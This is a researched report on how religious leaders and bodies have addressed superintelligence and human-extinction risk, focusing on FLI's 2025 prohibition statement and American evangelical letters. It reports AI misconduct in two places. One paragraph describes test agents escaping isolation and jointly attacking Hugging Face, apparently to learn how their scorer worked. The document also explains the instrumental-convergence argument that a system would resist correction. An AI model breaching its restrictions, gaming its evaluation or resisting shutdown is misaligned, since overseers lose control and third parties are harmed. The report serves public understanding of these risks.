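# Faith communities on superintelligence and the risk of human extinction from AI

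## The extinction argument and how religious bodies speak on public questions

Superintelligence is AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying to, and some of the field's most knowledgeable researchers think the attempt could kill every human being. For years, computer scientists and philosophers worried about this, while religious bodies that wrote about AI focused mostly on work, dignity, privacy and weapons. In October 2025 a number of religious leaders signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and in 2026 Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of an encyclical, a papal letter that ranks among the most authoritative forms of ordinary Catholic teaching. The significance of such a signature or letter depends on the argument behind it and the office of the person who signed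 it.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Many people in the industry expect it to come first. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and values that its makers or users intend. Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. "Existential risk" also includes outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its prospects.

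Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different test, which is whether developers can still reliably predict or steer what the system does. It also adopts the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive and active loss of control. The loss is passive when people hand more and more decisions to machines until nobody can oversee them in practice, and active when a system works around the people who supervise it. The extinction argument is mostly about active loss of control. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but control may not require alignment, since people might keep a badly aligned system in check with enough outside safeguards.

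### From building to extinction

The argument starts with what companies intend to build. In 2025 Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, both named superintelligence as a goal. Experts differ widely on whether and when they will succeed. AI that builds AI could speed up progress. According to ZENIT (2026), a Catholic news agency, the AI company Anthropic warned in June 2026 that systems might design their own successors with little human help, though it added that this had not fully happened and might never happen.

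The next claim is that nobody can yet show how to control such a system. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, holds a very strong version of it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sets out his argument premise by premise, based on an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that to guarantee safety, engineers would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second try after a fatal mistake. Meanwhile, the system would be rewriting itself and perhaps storing parts of its code elsewhere.

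Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argued the opposite in a separate interview. He said that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that new methods spread through the industry too fast for any one actor to keep a decisive lead. He also expects people to have their own AI assistants, which will block manipulation by hostile AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Neither man fully answers the other. Yampolskiy's premises show that nobody can guarantee safety for ever, but not that disaster is likely. LeCun's examples of countermeasures come from technologies whose failures left people alive to respond, which extinction would not.

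The extinction argument needs only a very capable system whose goal differs from the one its makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and almost any goal fails if somebody switches the system off or rewrites the goal. A system that is good at finding means to its end would therefore tend to acquire resources and avoid correction, whatever its goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The system need not be malicious or conscious, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the belief that the argument requires consciousness as a common misconception. This matters for religious readers because much theological writing on AI asks whether a machine could have a soul or a mind, and the extinction argument does not depend on the answer.

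*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration of a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. People die because the system uses them, and everything they live on, as material.

The final step of the argument, from a system that nobody can correct to the death of everyone, is also the vaguest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that proponents concede they cannot predict precisely what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do. They expect only that humanity would not survive it, and that nobody could undo the mistake of switching it on before solving alignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) lists two other possible outcomes short of extinction, in which humanity loses control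 over its future or people lose the capacity to lead flourishing lives. It also warns that even if alignment succeeds, the few people who control an obedient AGI would hold unprecedented power. Religious texts often discuss this last danger, which is distinct from extinction.

Koçak and colleagues studied the nature of this disagreement by sorting 209 conclusions about existential risk from the same podcast, 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They found that the two sides rarely differ over present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the researchers used language models to extract the premises, though two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. If the finding is even roughly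 right, it is awkward for clergy. A bishop can say with authority that the end of humanity would be a terrible wrong, but hardly anyone in the debate denies that, and his office gives him no special knowledge of how likely it is.

The direct evidence on likelihood is thin. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and a system's ability to copy itself. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. For one property, a system's awareness of its own situation, the evidence leaned the other way. No study scored highly for testing systems in realistic conditions, and the systems dated from mid-2025 or earlier. The two lead authors work at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the US non-profit that organised the 2025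 call for a prohibition, although their verdict is cautious. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, also found it hard to be extremely confident in either direction.

Despite this uncertainty, prominent people treated the risk as serious. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement included no estimate of the risk and no remedy, so people who agreed on little else could easily sign it.

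The argument reached a much wider public in 2026, after an accident at OpenAI and a change of mind by Amodei. In July OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on computer-security problems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it considers often unreliable. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited the attack and AI's growing part in building AI as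 his reasons to slow down. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination between governments worldwide, but no halt. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked why the industry should police itself. The attack is real evidence that agents can slip past their makers' restrictions, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because the harm that Amodei feared within six to twelve months was a takeover of the internet costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

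### How much a religious statement binds

If a pope, a convention of delegates and a television preacher all condemned superintelligence in identical words, their condemnations would carry very different weight.

The Catholic Church has the clearest ranking of its public statements. An encyclical is among the most authoritative forms of a pope's ordinary teaching, and Catholics owe it serious assent even though it is not normally infallible. A note from the Vatican's doctrinal office, which officials write and the pope approves for publication, is also official teaching but ranks lower. A Vatican adviser who signs an open letter speaks only for himself, even if headlines emphasize his title. Even a text that a Vatican body drafts and promotes may fall outside official teaching. The Pontifical Academy for Life proposed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a document of shared commitments, but three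 days before the first signing, a text from the Holy See Press Office (2020) described it as "not an official text of the Academy".

Evangelicals, the Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible and personal conversion, have no office like the pope's. The president of an association of churches can write to a government on the association's behalf but cannot tell a member church what to believe. In the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, delegates called messengers vote on resolutions at an annual meeting. These resolutions bind no individual or entity, as a former head of the denomination's ethics commission explained in The Christian Post (2023), but they are a serious indicator of where Southern Baptists agree at the time. Because messengers vote on them, resolutions are arguably better evidence of members' opinions than a president's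 letter. A single preacher speaks only for himself, but some preachers have enormous audiences and can be influential despite having little formal authority.

In Islam, Judaism, Hinduism and Buddhism, no single office can settle a public question for the whole faith. Leaders of these faiths do sign documents on AI, but their authority is limited by the offices they hold. The senior figures who spoke at a multi-religious meeting in Hiroshima in July 2024 are a fair sample. Sheikh Abdallah Bin Bayyah chaired the national fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates, Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz belonged to a commission of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and the Reverend Yoshiharu Tomatsu chaired an interfaith organisation, Religions for Peace Japan.

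The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) cites a Pew Research Center figure that 85 percent of the world's people identify with a religion, adds that leaders of all major religions had signed the Rome Call, and concludes that the Call is "representative of most people on the planet". This does not follow, because people who identify as Hindu or Muslim have not thereby authorised anyone to sign for them.

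### Religious documents on AI, 2019 to 2024

The Southern Baptists' Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) published twelve articles of principles on AI in April 2019, and about 65 evangelical leaders were the first to sign. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) quotes the principles at length. None of the quoted passages discuss extinction, but some touch on control. The signatories deny that any technology should "usurp or subvert" the dominion God gave to humans, or that people can hand their moral responsibility to any AI "that will ever be created". These statements concern what people ought to allow and don't address whether people could stop a system that resisted them. The signatories were calm about the future, saying that nothing humans create will thwart God's plan or "supplant humanity as His image-bearers". In ERLC's *Nine months later*, the project's leader listed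 advanced AGI among the issues that were "not pressing yet". He also wrote that the group did not claim to speak for all evangelicals.

The Rome Call followed in February 2020. Its first signatories were the president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, executives of Microsoft and IBM, the head of the UN's food agency and an Italian minister. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) sets out six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. It does not mention extinction or loss of control. The closest it comes is a wish that technology should support people, who should not be "gradually replaced by technologies that behave like rational actors". A short introduction to the Call in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) refers to people being replaced "in the workplace", which suggests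 that the phrase is about jobs, though out of context it could be read as a warning about human extinction.

In June 2023 the Southern Baptist messengers adopted a resolution that Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023) describes as probably the first statement on AI ethics by a major denominational body. They met two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, but the resolution makes no reference to it. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* grants that AI may "surpass human ability in particular ways" and asks leaders in government and industry for "the utmost care and discernment". It does not mention loss of control. In the closing paragraph, the messengers confess that God will bring about the end of the world "in His own time and in His own way" and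 that no technology can usurp his power, but they do not address whether humans might destroy themselves first.

The Hiroshima meeting of July 2024 brought the Rome Call to eleven religions, including Buddhism, Shinto, Hinduism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith, and produced two further texts. Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* applies the Call's six principles to generative AI, which produces text and images, and covers misinformation, bias and privacy. It does not discuss extinction or loss of control.

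The other text, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal*, came much closer to discussing catastrophe, in the context of war. It recalls the atomic bomb of 1945 and warns of "a real danger" that states will leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI "without human involvement". It also mentions ensuring "the sustainability of the human race", which is about as close as any of these documents comes to discussing the survival of the species. Pope Francis had sent the meeting a similar message, asking for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and writing that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being, as McLellan (2024) reported in *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*. The Appeal describes a passive loss of control, in which people give a lethal decision to a machine, but does not discuss a machine taking that decision against its makers' will, as in the extinction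 argument.

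## The Statement on Superintelligence and its religious signatories

Fifteen months after the Hiroshima meeting, religious leaders signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which concerns machines that their makers might be unable to control. The Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October 2025. After a short preamble, the statement calls in one sentence for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in".

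### What the signatories asked for

The signatories want to stop companies from building superintelligence, not just from selling or using it. A company that trained such a system and kept it in a locked laboratory would still break the prohibition. The preamble opens with the hope that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and the prohibition would not cover other AI, including the chatbots now on sale and even AGI.

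The prohibition can end only when both conditions hold, and even then a government could keep it, because the words "not lifted before" only set a minimum. The first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so they would need confidence in the companies as well as in the method. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, scientists should never agree, and the prohibition would last for ever. Someone more optimistic about the research might expect it to end within a decade, and both could sign the same sentence without noticing that they disagree.

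Public buy-in is a separate condition from safety, so the prohibition would stand if the public still said no, even if every computer scientist were satisfied. This gives religious leaders a more natural place in the debate than the safety condition does, because they belong to the public whose consent the signatories demand and speak to very large parts of it.

The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists, which scientists would count, what share of them would have to agree, or whether researchers employed by AI companies would be included. It also does not say whether the public means Americans or everyone, or whether a poll would be enough to show public support or people would have to vote. It names no government, treaty, inspector or penalty.

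It is also unclear where superintelligence begins. The preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In FLI's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) lowered this to "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at two thirds of such tasks would be a superintelligence by Hardin's definition but not by the preamble's. Developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, so a prohibition on development would need an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run, but the signatories did not propose one.

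Extinction appears only in the statement's preamble, at the end of a list of concerns that runs from economic obsolescence and disempowerment through lost freedoms, dignity and control to national security and "even potential human extinction". The list seems to rise in severity, so coming last need not make extinction the least important concern. Still, FLI presents these as concerns that the companies' plans have raised, and does not claim that every signatory shares all of them. The only concerns the demand itself addresses are safety and control.

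The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* mentioned extinction in the sentence that people signed, so every signatory endorsed the view that the risk deserves a worldwide effort. Those who signed the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* endorsed a prohibition, and may have done so out of concern for jobs, dignity or democratic consent. A religious leader's signature on the 2025 text is therefore good evidence that the leader wants superintelligence stopped for now, but almost no evidence of what the leader thinks about extinction.

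### The religious signatories

Hardin put "Faith Leaders" in the headline of the press release. The three it names, Paolo Benanti, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, are all Christians, one Catholic and two evangelical. The release names no bishop, rabbi or imam, and nobody from Hinduism or Buddhism. The tens of thousands of signatories very probably include other clergy, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not highlight any at the launch or in its October newsletter a week or so later. The newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, sorts the notable names into scientists, business leaders, AI company executives, artists, and political and media figures, and has no group for religious leaders.

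Benanti is a Franciscan friar, and Hardin gives his role as "Papal AI Advisor". Diario Extra's *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial* describes him as an adviser to the pope and the Vatican's main expert on AI, and he is the only religious signatory the newspaper names. The press release includes no comment from him, so his reasons for signing have to come from his other writing. Because the headline of Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* identifies him by his papal role, a reader might easily conclude that the Vatican backed the prohibition, though nobody at FLI or Transformer claimed that.

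Moore, a minister, leads the Congress of Christian Leaders. Transformer describes him as one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, and takes his signature as further evidence that worry about AI is strong on the religious right, though one signature is weak evidence for that. Kim is president of the National Association of Evangelicals, a group of American churches and denominations.

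Moore and Kim both seem to have signed as individuals. Hardin calls them "evangelical leaders" and doesn't mention either man's organisation. FLI's procedure also suggests this, because its staff verify signatures on open letters by confirming that a particular person has signed. The National Association of Evangelicals publishes a summary of its work on AI that includes a podcast with Max Tegmark, FLI's president, and a statement that Kim signed at a summit in Rome, apparently the day after FLI launched the Statement on Superintelligence. The summary does not include the Statement on Superintelligence itself. This omission proves little, but the association would probably have mentioned the Statement if it had formally backed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

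The two evangelicals raised somewhat different objections in their comments for FLI's press release. Moore wants companies to build powerful tools quickly for medicine and other practical uses, but he rejects "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". He calls creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and "completely unnecessary". Kim objects to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters". He worries that it would spoil AI's potential to relieve suffering, and he does not want people to "rush to build machines and mechanisms we cannot control".

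Kim's position fits the Statement. He would have no stated reason to object if somebody set the moral limits and solved the control problem. Moore goes further than the text he signed. Research might one day reduce the danger enough for scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe, but if building it is immoral in itself, their agreement would not make it right. Moore's comment is too short to show whether he meant this or only that it is immoral to build something so dangerous, which would put him close to Kim.

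Neither minister mentions extinction. Among the signatories Hardin quotes, only Mark Beall and the computer scientist Stuart Russell use the word. Beall also warns of "human hubris" and of power without moral restraint, which sounds more like a sermon than anything the two ministers say. The ministers' comments, which a secular reader could fully agree with, do not mention God, scripture or the image of God.

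Moore's comment reuses a sentence about tools and uncontrollable machines from a letter that he and another evangelical minister, Samuel Rodriguez, sent the president in May 2025. Perrigo reported on the letter in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, and FLI hosts it on its website as Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI*. In the letter, the sentence begins "As people of faith, we believe", words that Moore left out in October. The contrast between helpful tools and needless superintelligence also runs through the rest of the press release. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, like Moore, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and Tegmark told the news agency AFP that people can want AI to cure cancer and still oppose superintelligence. Outsiders can't tell who borrowed from whom, and people who share a view often share phrases. Still,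 Moore's comment is weak evidence of an independent religious argument against superintelligence.

FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, also made a larger claim about religion, saying in the press release that the companies' path was out of step with what "religious leaders feel is right". Three Christians, two of them American evangelicals, are not enough to support that generalisation. The claim that the Rome Call represented most people on the planet has the same weakness, though Aguirre put his more casually.

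### The date and the number of signatures

The Statement launched on 22 October 2025, but FLI's own pages give different launch dates and signature counts. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) is timestamped shortly after 04:00 UTC that day, and FLI's October newsletter gives the same date. Hardin's press release begins with "Today" and announces the launch, but it is dated 27 March 2026, which is probably when FLI republished it on a new page. FLI's list of its open letters dates the Statement to 22 September 2025, exactly a month early.

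SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) and CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* both reported that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had more than 700 signatories on the first morning. FLI announced more than 15,000 later that day and had almost 65,000 by the end of October. Later totals conflict, with 134,015 on FLI's list of open letters and 71,390 on the Statement's own site.

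The higher figure appears to be the older one, so growth in signatures probably doesn't explain the difference. FLI filters signatures for spam and duplicates and has staff review them, so it may have removed many. It may also have changed how it counts a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, which accounts for 5,000 of the 71,390. The lower total is safer to use because it comes from the Statement's own site, which specifies what the total includes. Neither figure shows how many signatories are believers or clergy, so neither is good evidence of religious opinion.

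### The poll

FLI released an American opinion poll with the Statement, and Hardin used it to argue that public buy-in was "sorely" lacking. The research firm behind the poll interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm reached them online, through text messages and a survey panel, and weighted the answers to match the national population. The stated margin of error, plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, is the standard figure for a simple random sample of 2,000, so it doesn't account for the weighting or for any difference between people who answer online surveys and people who don't.

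Hardin reports that only 5 percent of respondents supported the status quo, which the release describes as unregulated development, while 73 percent supported robust regulation. Sixty-four percent thought that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds that people preferred something like the oversight of medicines to self-regulation by the industry.

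The 64 percent combines two groups that Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, reported separately. Thirty percent said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 percent said it should be developed only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The first group is stricter than the Statement and close to the strong reading of Moore's comment. The second is closer to Kim's position. Transformer also reports that a majority considered extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to develop superhuman AI. This shows that people find the reason persuasive when an interviewer suggests it, but not that they were worrying about extinction beforehand.

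One objection to FLI's poll is that FLI wanted a particular result and could frame the questions. Wording does affect the answers to such polls. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on some AI research, in more neutral terms than the polling company YouGov had used. It found 51 percent in favour, compared with 58 to 61 percent in YouGov's polls. If FLI's wording had an effect of the same size, the true figure would be in the mid-fifties, which is still a majority. The effect might be larger for superintelligence, because many people have no settled opinion on it and may be swayed by the wording.

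An independent survey gives some support to the finding on regulation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reported that 65 percent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. It also found that 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42 percent expected a negative one. These questions were about AI in general, so the answers are only weak evidence of public opinion on prohibiting superintelligence.

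Tegmark overstated the results of FLI's poll when he said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who supported unregulated development. If so, he included people who were undecided and presented an answer about regulation as an answer about superintelligence. The poll also surveyed only Americans, so it can't show whether worldwide buy-in exists, if that is what the signatories demand.

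### The main objections

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made the most practical criticism. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that he and others objected that the statement did not explain how to carry out a moratorium, and that doing so would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that a statement of consensus is useful because it motivates people to work out the details afterwards. Both have a point. A statement that specified a limit on computing power, an inspectorate and a schedule of fines would have lost most of its signatories, and Steve Bannon and Susan Rice are unlikely to have agreed on it. But the signatories endorsed only a vague version, and nobody knows how many of them, religious or otherwise, would support a detailed one.

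FLI had also sought that breadth. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes the presence of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as part of the organisers' attempt to appeal to Trump's political movement. Moore's closeness to Trump would have served the same purpose, although there is no evidence that he signed for that reason.

Others thought a ban could never work. In *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»*, a post on a Spanish technology blog, Alvy (2025) compared prohibiting superintelligence to prohibiting rain in Galicia, a very wet part of Spain. The comparison is weak because nobody makes rain, whereas only a few companies with enormous data centres could currently attempt superintelligence, and governments can find data centres. Enforcement would become much harder if the computing power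 needed became cheap, or if a government were building the system itself.

TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say FLI's work will slow innovation and "cede ground to China in the AI race". The signatories call for a prohibition without saying where it should apply, so their statement does not address this objection. If the ban applied only in the United States, the critics would have a strong case. Supporters reply that it has to be international, and that a superintelligence nobody can control would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. This reply will persuade only people who already accept that control is the problem. Critics who think the winner of the race could control its system will still see a ban as helping China.

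A fourth complaint is that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI does now, and may help the companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are. Castanet's report on the launch raises the question of hype. The complaint is only partly fair to the preamble, since most of the concerns listed there are about work, freedom and dignity. It is weaker still against the religious signatories. The National Association of Evangelicals campaigned on chatbots that encourage self-harm and on sexually explicit AI-generated images in the same year that its president signed FLI's text. Time and attention are limited, but in this case present harms seem to have received more of both than superintelligence did.

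Russell replied to the charge that the signatories wanted to halt progress. In a comment for FLI's launch, he wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers believe has a significant chance of causing human extinction. He asked whether that was too much. Medicine is a helpful comparison, which FLI's poll also used, because a new drug cannot legally be sold until a regulator is satisfied that it is safe, and hardly anyone calls this a ban on drugs.

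The comparison with drug regulation also shows where Russell's reply falls short. Drug companies may develop a medicine before approval but need permission to test it on people and to sell it, whereas the signatories would prohibit development itself. Drug companies also know which regulator decides and what trials it requires, which the statement does not specify. Russell's reply also omits the second condition, public buy-in, which is not a safety measure. He describes something milder than the text, and Moore, who called the whole project immoral, describes something harsher. The thirty-word sentence has the advantage that both could sign it, but critics complain about it for the same reason.

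### What followed

On 23 October, the day after the launch, Moore and Kim signed another document at a Rome summit on AI ethics. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes it at length. Its signatories, Christian and Jewish leaders, draw a "collective moral red line" against building superintelligence before "we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". These conditions are nearly the same as FLI's, except that an unspecified "we" replaces the scientists. This makes the test easier for believers to adopt as their own, but even harder to apply.

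The Rome document contains much of what the ministers' comments lacked the day before. Its signatories ground human dignity in the belief that God made all people in his image and likeness, and they refuse to "idolize or worship AI, no matter its achievements". They include Jewish figures, who were missing from FLI's press release, such as Rabbi David Bashevkin of 18Forty, a Jewish media organisation, and Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research centre. Kristine Torjesen signed explicitly on behalf of BioLogos, the Christian organisation for faith and science that she heads.

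None of the passages that Christian Daily quotes mentions extinction. Most concern bias, unreliable systems, damage to human relationships and the loss of human judgement, though the demand that AI should remain a tool under human control does address loss of control. In explaining why she signed, Torjesen discusses facial recognition, surveillance and autonomous weapons.

FLI helped to coordinate the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. The coalition behind it announced the text on 4 March, according to FLI's news pages, although FLI's list of open letters dates it 24 March. TAG24 reports that the declaration contains 34 principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, human agency and liberty, and holding companies accountable. It is much more specific than the October 2025 statement. The coalition wants a ban on legal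 personhood for AI systems, compulsory labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

Organisations endorsed the Declaration in their own names, which makes it better evidence of institutional support than the Statement. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of about forty of them, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several groups that campaign on AI. At least three are religious: the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and the Blessed Mother Family Foundation. The Congress of Christian Leaders, Moore's organisation, joined five months after he signed the Statement. None of the three is a church or denomination, and the logos do not include those of the National Association of Evangelicals or the Vatican.

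The Declaration moved the emphasis further from extinction. FLI's short summary describes companies replacing people in ever more roles and unaccountable institutions holding power, and contrasts this with a future in which AI protects dignity and liberty and strengthens communities. Religious documents on AI have raised such concerns since 2019, and a religious body could endorse them without taking a view on whether AI might cause human extinction.

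By September 2026 politicians had begun to propose bans on superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to ban it in the UK and commit the government to seeking an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with a similar aim. Miotti has a stake in the debate, since he runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws and had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. He argues that the "pacing" of AI development favoured by company heads would do nothing about the risk of extinction. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, was milder, welcoming the calls that leaders made for pacing and coordination at the United Nations that month but asking for practical solutions. Miotti cites the 2025 Statement as proof that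 support for a ban crosses political lines, and names Bannon, Rice and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, but not Benanti, Moore or Kim.

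## American evangelical leaders and superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim signed the call for a prohibition in October 2025. Moore had already raised the subject in a letter to President Trump that May, and Kim was still writing about AI in the summer of 2026. The period between also included a joint statement with Jewish leaders, a second summit and a good deal of lobbying. Opposition to superintelligence grew sharper until October 2025, then became hard to find in what Kim and his association published, while Southern Baptists were writing mostly about how pastors should use AI.

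### The letter to President Trump

On 21 May 2025 Moore and Samuel Rodriguez released an open letter to Trump titled *Christianity in the Age of AI*. Rodriguez is pastor of a megachurch in Sacramento and president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. The best-known people to join them were Doug Clay, head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, and Tim Clinton, president of the American Association of Christian Counselors.

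Counts of signatories differ because the letter stayed open for new names. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* put the number at about a dozen on the day of release, Fox News counted 18 a week later, and the copy on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website has 32. Nine of those 32 give a role in the Assemblies of God or in Rodriguez's organisation. The rest include a Latter-day Saint, a retired Church of England vicar and several people who list no church office. Kim is not on the list, and nobody on it gives an office in the Southern Baptist Convention. The letter is good evidence of what Moore, Rodriguez and a few Pentecostal leaders thought, but much weaker evidence of what evangelicals in general thought.

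The ministers praised Trump as "the AI President" and told him that "Divine Providence", meaning God's direction of history, had made him the world's leader to guide AI as well. They wanted to accelerate the AI revolution "responsibly" rather than slow it. They wrote of the race with other countries, "There is no alternative. We must win," but added that America should not win at any cost. They wanted America to quickly develop powerful tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and beyond anyone's control.

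The ministers wanted the United States to win the AI race but did not want anyone to build superintelligence. Whether these aims are compatible depends on what winning means. Perrigo pointed out that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI first. If AGI leads to superintelligence, the ministers were urging the president to race towards something they did not want anyone to build. If winning means having the best medicines, factories and research, there is no contradiction, because a country could lead in all of these without building superintelligence. The ministers probably meant something like this, though they never defined winning.

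Even on the kinder reading, helpful tools and superintelligence are hard to separate in practice, because companies train general-purpose models. The same advances that make a model better at chemistry or programming may bring it closer to outperforming people at everything. A government that wanted the tools without superintelligence would need to know where to stop, and the letter doesn't specify a stopping point.

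The ministers mention extinction only once, when they quote Sam Altman's quip that AI might end the world but would produce "lots of great companies" along the way. They neither endorse nor dispute it. They also mention that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders have signed warnings about AI, but describe the danger in those warnings as "massive human suffering". This is milder wording than that of the best-known warning of this kind, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which was about extinction.

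They were much clearer about loss of control, since control is how they distinguish the tools they want from the machines they reject. Their other worries were mass unemployment, attacks by "nefarious actors" and a future without work. They claimed that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. They gave no examples, and the claim is doubtful even for their own tradition. Genesis gives it some support, since Adam has a garden to tend before the Fall, but painful toil comes later as a curse.

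In their letter, the ministers suggested that Trump convene an advisory council, or give the task to an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. People of faith, ethicists and others without a commercial motive would take part. Moore told The Christian Post that the council should be non-partisan, appointed on merit and independent of lobbyists, and that its main goal should not be economic or military dominance. The letter would not have given the council the power to halt a project, and a president could have ignored its advice.

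In the same interview, Moore described himself as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". The risks he listed included the use of AI as a weapon, the disruption of knowledge work and "uncontrollable machines". But he also warned against repeating the history of nuclear power, which he said the United States stopped building for thirty years because of "bad, paranoid policy". Five months later he signed a call to prohibit a technology before anyone had built it. An opponent of the prohibition could use his nuclear comparison against him. Moore's best answer would be that engineers knew how to control a reactor, whereas nobody knows how to control the machines he objects to. He did not make that distinction in the interview, though the letter comes close to it.

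### Why Trump's allies made the argument

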